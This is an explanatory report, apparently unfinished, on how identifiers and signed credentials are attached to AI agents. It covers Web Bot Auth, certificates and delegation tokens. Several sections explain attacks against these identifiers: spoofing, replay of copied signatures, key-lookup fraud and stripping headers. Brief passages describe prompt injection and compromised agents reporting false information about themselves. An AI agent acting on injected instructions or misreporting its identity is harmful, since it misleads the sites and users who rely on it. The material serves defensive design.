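# Who attaches identifiers to AI agents, and how they are protected against spoofing and removal

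## Identifiers attached by the deployer, and how they can be faked

An AI agent is a software system that pursues a goal with little human supervision and can search websites, send messages, fill in forms and pay for things. An agent identifier is a mark or string showing that an AI agent is taking part in an interaction and, in stronger forms, which agent it is. Identifiers range from a notice in a chat window that a bot is answering to a code that lets a bank trace one payment to one running agent. Researchers proposed them so that websites, banks and the public could decide how to deal with an agent, and so that investigators could find whoever was responsible when an agent did harm. Someone has to issue each identifier, which means creating it and vouching for it, and someone has to attach it to the agent's requests and other outputs.

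When a traveller asks an agent to book a flight, the traveller is the user. The developer built the agent, and there may be several developers, since one company can train the language model while another writes the software that gives the model memory, tools and a way of planning. The deployer runs the agent and serves it to users. Microsoft, for example, has deployed products built on OpenAI's GPT-4. The company behind the flight booking site is the service provider, and the compute provider supplies the machines the agent runs on. These roles come from *Visibility into AI Agents*, by Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024). They also gave the first detailed answer to who should attach an identifier.

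### Why the deployer attaches it

*Visibility into AI Agents* describes a scheme in which developers and deployers cooperate to implement the identifier, and the deployer adds it to what the agent sends out. The deployer can do this because it runs the system and can see each request before it leaves. When an agent books travel, the deployer can also see the traveller's instructions and the replies from every site the agent visits, while the booking site sees only a search and a purchase. Chan's blog summary of the paper, which has the same title, gives the example of a bank transaction in which the agent makes the payment and the deployer sends the bank a unique ID for that agent.

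This works best when one company controls most of the agent, but often no company does. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), which documents 30 prominent agents, illustrates the difficulty with HubSpot's Breeze, a tool businesses use to build their own agents. HubSpot cannot anticipate every setting in which a customer will use an agent, and the customer cannot inspect the underlying model. Such platforms generally leave it to the customer to tell people that they are dealing with an AI system. The identifier can therefore go missing if the companies do not cooperate as Chan and colleagues assumed.

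For 21 of the 30 agents, Staufer and colleagues found no documentation that the agent discloses by default that it is an AI system. Seven published stable names and network addresses that websites could use to recognise their traffic, and six used names resembling those of an ordinary Chrome browser. The researchers read public documents and did not test the agents, so some of the 21 may disclose that they are AI systems, but websites cannot plan around undocumented disclosure.

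A deployer that does attach identifiers has three things to decide, according to Chan and colleagues:

- **Which outputs carry the identifier.** An image could carry a watermark, a pattern hidden in the picture itself, while a request to a booking site could carry a header, a line of text sent ahead of the request. Watermarks are the weaker of the two, since a determined user may be able to remove them. The deployer might also mark only outputs that matter, such as purchases, or requests for computing power above some threshold.
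- **Who can see it.** For a payment the candidates are the bank, the other party and whoever runs the bank's software interface. Other agents may need to see it too, if anyone is to notice harm that arises from several agents interacting.
- **How specific it is.** It can show merely that some agent took part, or it can point to a particular one. Only a specific identifier lets an investigator link an action to an agent and, through it, to a user, developer and deployer.

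The deployer can also link attributes to the identifier, such as test results, past incidents, the agent's permissions or the names of the companies behind it. More attributes make the identifier more useful but also more intrusive, and Chan and colleagues suggest linking more of them for riskier activities.

They wrote very little about verification. For identifiers unique to each running agent, they suggested that deployers may need cryptographic methods like those of software attestation, in which a computer proves what code it is running. For agents that users run themselves, they added that independent bodies may have to certify identifiers. Chan mentions that a bank could demand a digital signature from the agent. Nobody specified who would hold the keys, what the signature would cover or how the bank would check it. Those details matter because a header is only text, and anyone can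 type a well-known deployer's name into one.

### Signatures and certificates

A digital signature makes such a name much harder to fake. The deployer generates a private key, which it keeps secret, and a linked public key, which it publishes. It combines the message with the private key to produce a short code, the signature. Anyone can then use the public key to check the signature against the message. The check succeeds only if the message was signed with the matching private key and has not changed since.

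RSA, one of the oldest signature schemes, shows how this is possible. Let the public key be the two numbers 33 and 3, and the private key the number 7. To sign the message "4", the deployer raises 4 to the power 7, which gives 16,384, and divides by 33. The remainder, 16, is the signature. The booking site, which knows only the public key, raises 16 to the power 3, which gives 4,096, and divides by 33. The remainder is 4, which matches the message. To work out the private key from the public one, an attacker would need the factors of 33. Those are easy to find, but real keys use numbers of 600 digits or more. (In practice the deployer signs a short digest of the message, computed by a fixed recipe, so that long messages need only short signatures.)

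A valid signature shows that a message was signed with a particular key, but not whose key it is. A scammer can generate a key pair in a moment and publish the public key under a deployer's name. A certificate guards against this by stating that a particular public key belongs to a particular name, and it is signed by a third party called a certificate authority. Secure websites use certificates in the same way. The authority checks who controls a site before issuing its certificate, and the visitor's browser, which holds a list of authorities it accepts, checks the certificate before opening a secure connection. Visitors still have to trust the authorities, but a short list of authorities is easier to monitor than millions of websites.

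Some of the mathematics behind current signatures may need replacing soon. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies did not name the affected schemes. Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, had been briefed, and in a post quoted by Tsai (2026) in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, he advised people to assume that the problem affects anything using RSA or elliptic curves, the two common families. Anthropic said the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the newer "post-quantum" standards of the US standards institute NIST, which rest on different mathematics. Otto (2026) reported in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant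 encryption* that the US National Security Agency has urged operators of national security systems to move to post-quantum schemes faster and to make their algorithms easy to swap. The same advice suits anyone designing agent identifiers, because an identifier that only works with RSA could become forgeable. Keys and certificates play the same role in the new schemes.

### Three attacks on an ID

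*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024), written by much of the same group a few months after the visibility paper, takes up the question that paper left open. It proposes an ID for every instance of an AI system, which is roughly one user's chat session (a user plus a history of interaction). The paper uses this unit because two sessions with the same product can behave very differently. One user may have given unusual instructions, or an attacker may have hijacked one of the sessions. Existing identifiers are too coarse to tell sessions apart, or work only within one service. An API token, the password-like string that software presents to an online service, identifies a user or device only to that service, so revoking a misbehaving agent's token doesn't stop the agent from using other services.

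The proposed ID consists of an identifier for the instance and a set of attributes. Similarly, the tail number on a particular Boeing 747 leads to that aircraft's own maintenance history. In a first version, deployers would link three attributes to the ID: a system card (the published document on how a system works and how it performed in tests), a database of incidents, and the IDs of any instances that this one descends from or that descend from it.

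Suppose the booking site now receives such an ID from the traveller's agent. Before the site can rely on it, four conditions have to hold:

1. The ID that arrives is the same as the one its author created.
2. The claimed author did create it.
3. The ID belongs to the instance that presented it.
4. The site trusts the author.

An attacker between the deployer and the site receiving an agent's ID could tamper with the ID, perhaps to delete a record of past incidents. The proposed defence is TLS, the encryption that secure websites already use, which exposes changes made in transit.

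In ID spoofing, an attacker writes a new ID and falsely claims that a trusted deployer made it, which breaks the second condition. Chan and colleagues suggest that the ID's author sign it and that a third party confirm who owns the public key. An attacker could still copy the deployer's name but could not produce its signature.

Instance spoofing is subtler because the ID is genuine. The attacker obtains an ID that a deployer issued to a well-behaved agent and presents it with a request from another agent. The deployer's signature remains valid because the ID is unaltered. To satisfy the third condition, the deployer has to bind the ID to the particular output. The paper points to C2PA, a standard for attaching signed statements of origin to images and other content. For the booking, the deployer would sign the ID and the purchase request together, so the ID would fail the check if someone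 moved it to a different request.

An attacker who captures the whole signed request could still send it again. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) describes access tokens that counter this by requiring a fresh signature for each use, covering details of the request that include the time and a number that is valid only once. Signed web requests build on similar ideas. The paper also stresses that agents are easy to clone, and that nothing cryptographic distinguishes one copy of a software image or access key from another. If the private key is stored with the agent, a copy can therefore sign as convincingly as the original. The deployer can keep the key from being copied with the agent by storing it on its own servers, outside the agent.

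Chan and colleagues set aside the fourth condition, trust in the author, and propose no defence for it. A certificate can confirm that a little-known deployer is who it claims to be, but that isn't enough reason to believe what the deployer writes about its agents.

This threat model also excludes removal. If a request arrives without an ID, the site has no signature to check and can't tell whether the request came from a person, an ordinary script or an agent whose ID someone removed. When the deployer sends the request from its own servers, the user has little chance to remove the ID. The risk grows as outputs pass through more companies and users. A company that buys access to a deployer's model and builds a product on it can fail to pass the ID on, so Chan and colleagues suggest that the company link to the original ID or copy its contents into the company's own ID. For images and text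 that users download and share, they suggest watermarks and metadata, but concede that nobody knows how well these withstand deliberate removal.

### Genuine IDs with false contents

An ID can pass all of these checks and still mislead. The cryptography shows that the deployer wrote the attributes and that nobody has altered them since, but not that they are accurate. Chan and colleagues give the example of GPT-4. OpenAI released new versions after the model's launch but, as of April 2024, had not updated its system card. A validly signed ID linking to that card would have pointed to a description of an older model. They suggest regular audits as a remedy.

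Attributes can also become false after the deployer signs them. For example, the traveller's agent might read a web page containing hidden instructions and begin to follow them (an attack known as prompt injection), while its ID stays the same. Besides impersonation, the threat model in *AgentDID* (2026) includes an attacker who compromises a genuine agent and makes it report false or outdated information about itself. Otsuka and colleagues find the same gap across current standards, which authenticate the container of an identity, such as a token or certificate, but do not check the model, its instructions or its next action. *Binding Agent ID* (2025) similarly argues that a valid key guarantees neither who operates an agent nor that its code is intact.

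A partial answer is to check the agent while it runs. In a scenario from *IDs for AI Systems*, a deployer or auditor checks an agent's interaction history for prompt injections and, if it finds none, adds a certification to the ID. The other party sees the certification before handing over sensitive data. This reduces privacy because the checker reads the whole history, and the certification covers only what happened up to the check. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) distinguishes the ID, which holds information about an instance, from certification, which provides assurance about its behaviour and properties.

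### Tracing a scam call

The case for identifying single instances is clearest in an investigation. Chan and colleagues imagine a user who sets up an agent to run telephone scams. The agent creates sub-agents, possibly with several deployers, and each sub-agent places calls through a telephone service. In this example, identifiers have the form `system_identifier:instance_identifier`. All instances of a system share the first part, and each has its own second part.

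Suppose a deployer called Alpha runs an agent with the identifier `alpha-3:7f21`. The agent creates one caller at Alpha, `alpha-3:9c04`, and another at a second deployer, Beta, which issues the identifier `beta-1:0b77`. When the Beta caller places a call, the telephone company receives its ID, which lists Beta as the deployer and `alpha-3:7f21` as the ancestor, and stores it in the call record. If a victim complains, the company finds the record and notifies the police, who go to Beta, with a warrant if they need its logs. The police then follow the ancestor link to Alpha, whose records connect `7f21` to a user account. The original agent's links to its descendants identify `alpha-3:9c04` and any other callers still running, which the deployers can shut down.

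The ID doesn't need to contain the scammer's name, because the deployer can use its internal records to trace the ID to an account. Those records identify only the account, so linking the agent to a legal person requires additional mechanisms.

The scheme is weakest at the link between Alpha and Beta, because Beta can record the right ancestor only if the request that created the caller arrived with Alpha's ID attached. A scammer who opens an account at Beta by hand and pastes in the calling instructions leaves no link to Alpha. The paper acknowledges that users can also pick deployers that issue no IDs, or run their own agents, and suggests that the telephone company require an ID before it provides a line. It also claims only a modest benefit, since police can already ask internet providers to trace the callers' network addresses. On a conservative reading, IDs save time in a case that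 investigators could have solved anyway.

If a scammer's agent spoofs someone else's ID, the trail leads to an innocent user, who may lack the money or expertise to show that the system failed. The paper therefore advises against treating an ID as sole or conclusive evidence.

### When an instance needs a new ID

The trail also depends on deployers assigning identifiers consistently, which is less obvious than it sounds, because users can copy, rewind and combine software sessions. These are the rules that Chan and colleagues suggest, some of them tentatively:

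| What the user does | What the deployer assigns | Links |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Starts a new chat | A new instance identifier | None |
| Reloads a saved chat | The old ID | To the original, if the deployer issues a new ID after all |
| Regenerates an answer and continues from both versions | A separate ID for each branch | To the common ancestor |
| Combines several instances into one system | A new ID for the combination | To each component |
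| Fine-tunes the system (trains it further on chosen data) | A new system identifier | To the original system's identifier |

The reasoning behind them is that an ID should lead to any history that could affect how the instance behaves now. A reloaded chat still contains its old conversation, so its past incidents remain relevant. Two branches share a past, but after they split they cannot affect each other unless they interact or use something in common, such as a bank account. An incident in one should therefore not automatically count against the other. A combination gets its own ID because its components can keep running alongside it. Fine-tuning changes the first half of the identifier because it can change how every instance behaves. Changing the underlying model does too, since ChatGPT running on GPT-4 is a different system from ChatGPT running on GPT-3.5.

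The rule for reloading is the least reliable. If a user opens the same saved chat in two windows and continues each differently, the chat branches, and a deployer that keeps the old ID on every reload will have two instances with the same ID.

The deployer cannot see some new instances. A user can write a program that sends questions to two instances, A and B, and merges their answers into a third system, C, on the user's own computer. The deployer sees only two ordinary sessions, and C acts on the merged answers without an ID. A user can also copy an old conversation into a new chat by hand, and the deployer will issue an identifier that shows no ancestor and no incidents. To catch this, a deployer could check the inputs of all of a user's sessions for similarities, but the paper suggests reserving this much inspection for high-stakes domains.

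## Web Bot Auth: agents that sign their web requests

Web Bot Auth is a protocol for signing the requests that agents and other bots send to websites. It identifies a whole service rather than one running agent, which makes it much simpler than the IDs Chan and colleagues proposed, and companies already use it. Cloudflare proposed it in May 2025 and began accepting the signatures that July (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining Web Bot Auth*). Cloudflare's network sits between many websites and their visitors, so it could start without waiting for a standard. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, set up a working group that October, and the group adopted a draft in September 2026. Thibault Meunier of Cloudflare and Sandor Major of Google edit the draft, and its details may still change.

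### Why names and addresses fail

Websites have long recognised bots by their User-Agent string and IP address. The User-Agent string is a line of text in which a browser or other program names itself, and any program can copy another's. Meunier and Major (2026) point out in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* that an agent driving the Chromium browser may want to present itself as Chromium so that pages display properly, but still want sites to distinguish its traffic from other traffic. According to Cloudflare's *Automatic request headers*, some requests from the company's own browser service for agents carry an ordinary Chrome string by default, and most customers can change the string. Cloudflare therefore adds separate headers that show where the requests came from.

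An IP address is the numeric address a request comes from. It is harder to fake, but it belongs to a machine rather than a company. Many agents run on rented cloud servers. The cloud platform publishes a server's address as its own, and the deployer publishes the same address as its agent's, but there is little proof that the deployer is renting that server. Addresses also pass from one tenant to another, so Rijo estimates that a list of them is out of date within a week. A deployer could buy its own block of addresses, but that is slow and expensive, and the block may have a bad reputation from its previous owner.

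A deployer could instead share a password with each website. That works for a few partners but not for an agent that might visit any site, and each extra site that holds the password makes it harder to replace and more likely to leak.

### How an agent signs a request

With Web Bot Auth, the deployer generates a key pair and publishes the public key in a file at a fixed place on its website. The agent's software signs each request with the private key and includes the address of the website that holds the file. The booking site, or a company that filters traffic for it, downloads the file, checks the signature, and keeps a copy of the file for later requests. The deployer and the booking site need no earlier contact.

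The protocol also needs no new certificate authority. The site downloads the key file over an ordinary encrypted connection, so the deployer's existing website certificate confirms which domain the file came from.

A signed request carries three extra headers. `Signature-Agent` gives the address of the keys, `Signature-Input` lists what the signature covers and on what terms, and `Signature` holds the signature itself. In Meunier and Major's sample, an agent requests a page from `origin.example.com`, and its headers contain the following:

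| Part of the headers | Value in the sample | Purpose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Address of the keys | `signer.example.com` | Shows the site where to look for the public key |
| Covered parts | The site's domain and the address of the keys | Nobody can change these without breaking the signature |
| `created` | 1700000000 | Time of signing, in seconds since the start of 1970 |
| `expires` | 1700011111 | Time after which the site should reject the signature |
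| `keyid` | `ba3e64==` | A fingerprint computed from the public key, which picks out the right key in the file |
| `tag` | `web-bot-auth` | Separates these signatures from ones made for other purposes |
| Signature | `abc==` | A placeholder for the real code |

Every signed request must have all of these, although the signature may cover the page's full address instead of the domain alone.

To sign the sample, the agent's software writes a short text consisting of the site's domain, the address of the keys and the terms in `Signature-Input`, and signs it with the private key. The site rebuilds the text from the request it received and checks the signature against it. If someone has changed the domain or the expiry time, the two texts differ and the check fails. The text doesn't include the page the agent asked for, so the check won't detect a change to that.

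### Replaying a signature

The sample signature is valid for 11,111 seconds (just over three hours), from 22:13:20 on 14 November 2023 until 01:18:31 the next morning (UTC). Suppose the traveller's agent used it to view a list of flights, and somebody copied the headers from a server log. Until the signature expired, that person could attach them to a request for any page on the booking site, or to a purchase, and the site would attribute the request to the agent's deployer. The copied headers would fail on every other site because the signed text contains the booking site's domain.

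The agent can narrow this by signing more of the request:

| What the signature covers | What a person with a copy can send before it expires |
| --- | --- |
| The domain | Any request to any page of the site |
| The domain and method (GET to read a page, POST to submit a form) | Any request of the same kind to any page |
| The domain, method and path (the part of the address that names the page) | The same kind of request to the same page, with different search terms or form contents |
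| The method and full address, including search terms | The same request with different form contents |
| The method, full address and a digest of the contents | Little more than an exact repeat |

Meunier and Major recommend covering more than the domain but require neither that nor the digest. Most automated traffic only reads pages, and an agent that computes a digest has to hold the whole message before sending it. The digest matters a great deal for a flight purchase, because the form probably contains the passenger's name and the dates. If the signature covers the full address, a server along the way may break it by reordering the search terms.

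OpenAI's agent signs more of a request than the sample does. Castle's *How to authenticate OpenAI Operator requests using HTTP message signatures* reproduces a request whose signature covers the method, path and domain, and expires after an hour. Until then, someone who copied it could repeat the same kind of request to the same page.

A shorter expiry also helps, whatever the signature covers. The draft recommends no more than 24 hours. Cloudflare suggests about a minute, which would cut the sample's window by a factor of 185. The signer's and site's clocks then have to agree closely, or the site will reject legitimate requests.

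A program can replay a request many times even within a minute. To stop that, the agent can include a nonce, a number it uses only once, and the site can refuse any request whose nonce it has already seen. But all the servers that handle the site's traffic then need to share an up-to-date record of nonces. The draft lets each site decide whether to check nonces, and Cloudflare recommends the one-minute expiry because it doesn't check them.

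### Why the site must look up the address and key together

A site that keeps copies of many deployers' keys could file them by fingerprint alone. That would be a serious mistake, and an attacker with a domain of their own could exploit it as follows:

1. The attacker publishes a key on `attacker.example` and sends the booking site an honestly signed request. The site downloads the key and stores it.
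2. The attacker sends a second request, signed with the same key, but gives `signer.example.com` as the address of the keys.
3. The site finds the fingerprint among its stored keys, checks the signature and sees that it is valid. It records the request as coming from `signer.example.com`.

The signature covers the false address, but this doesn't prevent the fraud because the attacker wrote the address before signing. The real owner of `signer.example.com` can't detect or stop the fraud. The booking site never downloads the owner's key file, so changing the keys in it has no effect.

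Meunier and Major therefore require sites to look up the address and key as a pair. The booking site would find no record of the attacker's key under `signer.example.com`, so it would download that domain's key file. The attacker's key isn't in the file, so the site must not attribute the request to `signer.example.com`. With this rule, the protocol stops ID spoofing, at least by attackers who have neither stolen a private key nor taken over the deployer's website.

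### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature proves that somebody holding a key published at the given address signed the covered parts of the request. Meunier and Major add that it does not establish who operates the agent, whether the agent is benign, or whether anyone authorised the request.

It can be unclear who operates an agent, because anyone can register a domain. A scammer could register one that resembles an airline's name, publish a key there and sign every request correctly. If the domain gets a bad reputation, the scammer can abandon it and register another. Preventing this is not a goal of the draft, because the protocol is meant for honest deployers that want sites to recognise them across visits.

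The signature may also come from a company other than the one running the agent, because many agents rent a browser that runs on another company's servers. The draft allows both companies to sign the same request. In its example, Alice's agent signs first, and the browser company then signs a text that includes the agent's signature. The second signature shows the booking site that the browser company forwarded a request carrying the agent's signature, but not that Alice's agent had authorised the company to act for it.

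An agent that has fallen for a prompt injection still signs with the same key, so a valid signature doesn't show that the agent is benign. Even an agent working as intended may be unwelcome on a particular site. Cloudflare says that "there are wanted bots and there are unwanted humans", and that site owners need to know about intent and behaviour.

Authorisation is a separate matter. In *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, digital identity specialist Heather Flanagan (2026) observes that knowing which software is making a request reveals very little about whether a site should allow it. Proving the traveller's permission requires a delegation credential.

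The protocol does not prevent removal. An agent can leave its requests unsigned, and a server between the agent and the site can strip the headers despite the draft's request to leave them in place.

### Changing keys and losing them

Deployers should replace their keys from time to time, and Web Bot Auth makes this easy because the identifier is the address, not the key. The deployer adds the new key to its file and deletes the old one after a while. Sites that trusted the address continue to trust it. In the draft's sample key file, the key is valid for 30 days.

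A stolen key is a bigger problem because the protocol has no way to revoke one. The deployer can delete the key from its file, but a site will accept the key until the site's copy of the file expires. The sample file allows sites to keep a copy for 24 hours. If the deployer deletes a stolen key at noon, a site that downloaded the file at 11:59 can keep accepting the thief's requests until 11:59 the next day. A short expiry on each signature doesn't help, because the thief can sign new requests. The deployer could let sites keep the file for only a few minutes, but they would then have to download it much more often.

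The weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed may force deployers to replace their signature algorithms, not just individual keys, since the draft's test examples use RSA and Ed25519, an elliptic-curve scheme. The protocol accepts any algorithm in the official registry for web signatures, so a deployer could switch to a post-quantum scheme listed there if the sites checking its signatures support it.

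### Who signs and who checks

By September 2026 several large companies were signing at least some of their agents' requests, according to Rijo. OpenAI signs requests from ChatGPT agent. Amazon signs browser traffic from Bedrock AgentCore, its service for running agents, with a key that belongs to the service. Amazon plans to give customers their own keys. Until then, a site can tell that a request came from Amazon's service but not which customer is behind it. Vercel, Shopify and Stytch have added support for the protocol, and Visa and Mastercard have built payment schemes on it.

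Google uses Web Bot Auth to sign only some of the requests from Google-Agent, its agent that browses for users. In May 2026 it published instructions for verifying the agent and described its use of signatures as experimental. It advises sites to keep relying on IP addresses and reverse DNS, which looks up the domain name registered for an address, and to treat signatures as a supplement. A valid signature can confirm that a request came from Google, but a missing one doesn't show that the request is fake, so a site that blocked every unsigned request from Google-Agent would turn away real users.

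Websites can check signatures themselves, but usually a company that filters their traffic does it for them. Cloudflare checks signatures across its whole network and treats deployers' traffic as verified only after they register their key files.

### Cloudflare as gatekeeper

Cloudflare also keeps a list of agents it recognises. Lee's *The age of agents* describes this "signed agents" programme, launched in August 2025. To qualify, an agent must generally act for end users rather than for a single company, the platform it runs on must sign its requests, and it must comply with Cloudflare's policy. Deployers apply through a form. The first four entries were ChatGPT agent, Block's Goose, and the browser platforms Browserbase and Anchor Browser. Cloudflare publishes the list with each agent's traffic patterns, and announced that its larger customers would be able to set one rule for all the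 agents on it.

Agent Community's essay *Web Bot Auth, not for agents* objects that this makes Cloudflare a gatekeeper. A deployer has to apply, satisfy the policy and reach a minimum volume of traffic, and Cloudflare removes inactive agents from its list. The traffic minimum seems especially hard on newcomers, which may struggle to reach it if sites turn them away for not being listed.

Part of the reply is in the essay itself, which concedes that the list is quality control for paying customers. A signature from an unfamiliar domain gives a site no reason to trust the agent, and few site owners have time to investigate every new one. The protocol also doesn't depend on Cloudflare's list, since any site can download the keys and apply its own policy. Cloudflare and Amazon have published a format that others could use for their own lists.

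This argument defends the protocol well, but the programme less well. Browserbase compares a signed identity to a passport, whose usefulness depends on how many parties accept it. As long as most checking happens at companies like Cloudflare, a deployer that wants its agents admitted has a strong reason to meet Cloudflare's terms. Competing lists would reduce that pressure, but only if sites used them.

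### One signature for millions of users

A listed agent's valid signature identifies its deployer, but not which user is behind a request. If one user tests stolen passwords on the booking site, the site can either block the agent, which also shuts out honest travellers, or let the attack continue.

*Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)*, a November 2026 position paper by Cloudflare's Bryan Becker, takes up this problem. It deals mainly with agents that run on a company's servers, such as Meta's Muse and OpenAI's Dots. Rijo (2026), in *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues*, reports its main principle that an agent acting between a user and a site should not change their business relationship or the security responsibilities of anyone involved. A site should be able to recognise a user, serve them and hold them accountable as if they had visited in person.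 The agent and its deployer should be accountable as well, because an agent can work around the clock and do many things at once.

Becker lists 14 problems that agents cause for websites, including disputed purchases and articles that agents read without anyone seeing the adverts. He also sets out four levels of user identity, so that a site can know some things about a user without knowing everything. Cloudflare announced a coalition called Trusted Agent Delegation to turn these ideas into open standards and take the work to the IETF. Cloudflare did not name the other members, so it is unclear whether the deployers whose cooperation the coalition needs have agreed to take part.

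Cloudflare's customers can already use a narrower tool, the Hashed User ID, which identifies a user's account at a site by a hash. A hash is a short code computed from some input in a way that is hard to reverse. With this ID, the booking site can block the account involved in the password attack while other customers keep using the same agent. Cloudflare's *Follow the thread* (2026) explains that the company generates these codes on its own network, so a site can use them without the deployer issuing or attaching anything. They are of little use against an agent that reads pages without logging in.

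Cloudflare has a commercial interest in identifying agents. Its *The Internet has a second audience* (2026) reports that more than half the traffic reaching sites on the company's network is automated, and promotes tools for identifying agents, controlling their access and charging them for it. Sites have to identify crawlers (bots that collect web pages) to charge them, and Cloudflare opened a trial of such charges on the same day in July 2025 that it began accepting signatures in its programme for verified bots. The problems Becker describes may be real, but the paper's emphasis on costs to websites suits a company that sells websites protection.

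Better identification could harm users. Flanagan worries that sites could use the information agents exchange to follow one person from site to site. An agent's requests can reveal more than ordinary browsing does. A flight search shows that somebody may travel, but the instructions behind it might mention a medical condition, a budget and a job interview the traveller's employer doesn't know about. Meunier and Major also warn that a key tied to one person could be used to track them, and suggest keys that represent a company, a role or a bot.

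## Credentials for delegation and for dealings between agents

A traveller asks an agent to find a hotel room in Lisbon for at most €150 a night. The agent contacts a booking agent run by another company, and the booking agent creates a sub-agent to reserve the room. The hotel receives a web request from a program the traveller has never heard of. A signature on the request could show which company sent it, but not that a customer wants the room and has allowed this program to reserve it.

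*Infrastructure for AI Agents* describes identity binding, in which someone authenticates a person or company and then links that identity to an agent or its actions. The identity needn't be public. A trusted intermediary could hold it and release it only when needed for a dispute or investigation.

### Three tokens for one agent

Two standards behind the "log in with" buttons on many websites already do something similar for people. OAuth lets a user give one service limited access to their account on another without sharing a password. For example, a traveller can let a calendar service read their itinerary from an airline. The traveller logs in and approves the request, and the calendar service receives an access token to present whenever it fetches the itinerary. OpenID Connect adds information about who the user is. A company such as Google, acting as the OpenID provider, checks the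 login and signs an ID token that other websites can verify.

South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, extend both standards to agents. The traveller logs in to an OpenID provider, registers the agent there and issues a delegation token, a signed statement of what the agent may do. The agent's requests then rely on three tokens:

| Token | Who signs it | What it contains |
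| --- | --- | --- |
| User's ID token | The OpenID provider | Information about the traveller, as in an ordinary login |
| Agent-ID token | The description names no signer, but the agent's owner controls the keys | An identifier for the agent and, optionally, its capabilities, limitations and links to other systems |
| Delegation token | The traveller | References to the other two tokens (such as their hashes), the agent's permissions, and an expiry time or an address for checking revocation |

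The booking company checks that the first two tokens are valid and that the delegation token refers to them. It also checks the traveller's signature, the expiry time and whether the permissions cover the request. The references stop an attacker from combining one traveller's permission with another agent's token, but a thief who copies all three tokens would still pass these checks. To prevent this kind of instance spoofing, the agent also has to sign each request with a key that the thief lacks.

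The traveller's signature is difficult to obtain because an ordinary "log in with" account doesn't come with a signing key. A deployer could keep a key for each user, but it could then sign delegations the user never saw. South and colleagues suggest that companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could act as OpenID providers for their own agents without changing the user's experience. But the hotel would then depend on one company to vouch for both the user and the agent.

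In the proposal, a language model also turns "at most €150 a night" into a draft rule that software can enforce, and the traveller approves it. Ordinary software then applies the rule, so the limit holds even if someone tricks the agent. Drafting remains vulnerable, because the traveller may overlook a mistake or an attacker may manipulate the model. The booking company must also enforce the rule, because the agent might not follow it.

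### When the traveller is away

Otsuka and colleagues point out that OAuth assumes a person is present to consent. An agent watching hotel prices may find the right room at three in the morning, when its user may be asleep.

Letting the agent use the traveller's own login is easy, but the hotel's records then can't distinguish the agent's actions from the traveller's. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, recommends "on behalf of" tokens instead. These contain two identities, typically the traveller's in a field called `sub` and the agent's in one called `act`. According to figures that Otsuka and colleagues cite, only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as having identities of their own, while 45.6% run them on shared access keys.

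An agent can also request consent later. With a standard called CIBA, it contacts the identity provider, which sends a prompt to the traveller's phone, and the agent does other work while it waits. This works for booking a single hotel room. But an agent managing an advertising budget could make hundreds of changes in seconds, and a person who receives that many prompts will soon approve them without reading them. Otsuka and colleagues conclude that CIBA can't keep up with autonomous agents.

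South therefore favours limits set in advance, with prompts only for unusual requests. Google's Agent Payments Protocol works this way. The traveller signs an "intent mandate" containing the instructions, and a second mandate approves a particular purchase. The agent can produce the second mandate itself if the purchase exactly meets the conditions of the first.

### Passing permission down the chain

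OAuth also assumes a single step of delegation, from a user to one service, but the Lisbon reservation involves three steps. Otsuka and colleagues found in April 2026 that no production-ready standard would let the hotel trace such a chain back to the traveller.

Nagabhushanaradhya (2025), in *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0*, proposes a format for doing so. Each step records who gave permission, who received it, when, and for what. The chain for the reservation might look like this:

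| Step | Who gives permission | Who receives it | Permissions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Traveller | Traveller's agent | Search, reserve, pay |
| 2 | Traveller's agent | Booking agent | Search, reserve |
| 3 | Booking agent | Sub-agent | Reserve |

The hotel would have to make seven checks:

1. The steps are in chronological order.
2. The hotel trusts the issuer of each step.
3. The recipient in each step is the giver in the next.
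4. No step adds permissions that the giver lacked.
5. The request respects any other limits, such as the price.
6. Any signatures on individual steps are valid.
7. The chain satisfies the hotel's own policy, for example on length.

If the sub-agent tried to charge the traveller's card, the hotel should refuse, because the traveller's agent did not pass on permission to pay.

The sixth check is weaker than it looks because the format doesn't require signatures on individual steps. Without them, the hotel has to trust that whoever signed the finished token recorded the earlier steps honestly. The fourth check works only if companies agree on what permissions mean, and Otsuka and colleagues note that companies have no shared vocabulary for this. For example, "reserve" might include taking a deposit at one company but not at another.

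The booking agent can obtain the sub-agent's narrower permission in two ways, according to South. It can request a new token from a central server, which takes time but makes permission easier to revoke. Or it can use a format such as Macaroons, in which the holder of a token can restrict it further without contacting anyone. Each added restriction changes the code that authenticates the token, so the sub-agent can't remove it. These tokens are harder to revoke because no server records how many versions exist. If the traveller cancels the trip, the sub-agent may still hold a working token, though restricting that token to one reservation would limit the harm it could do.

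### Does the identifier name the software or the instance?

Sub-agents create another problem. Flanagan reports that two working groups at an IETF meeting in San Francisco in November 2026 discussed the identifiers OAuth assigns to client software. People have often been vague about whether such an identifier refers to a piece of software or to one running instance of it.

If the sub-agent starts making false reservations and the hotel can identify only its software, the hotel again has to block honest users of that software too. An instance identifier lets the hotel block only that sub-agent, but new instances will keep arriving with identifiers it has never seen. The hotel therefore needs both kinds of identifier. Nagabhushanaradhya's format requires an instance identifier as well as the agent's type, model and provider.

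Assigning instance identifiers is easier within one company than between companies. A system called SPIFFE can issue a short-lived certificate to a running program after checking properties such as the machine it runs on and the digest of its software image. Otsuka and colleagues report that the payments company Block uses SPIFFE with OAuth in production. But a hotel dealing with a booking company's agent can't inspect that company's machines, so it has to trust the company's checks.

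An identifier also needs an accountable owner. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects agents to tools and data, adopted a method that lets any client register automatically and receive an OAuth identifier. South warns that this creates large numbers of clients with no record of the developer or company behind them.

### What an Agent Card authenticates

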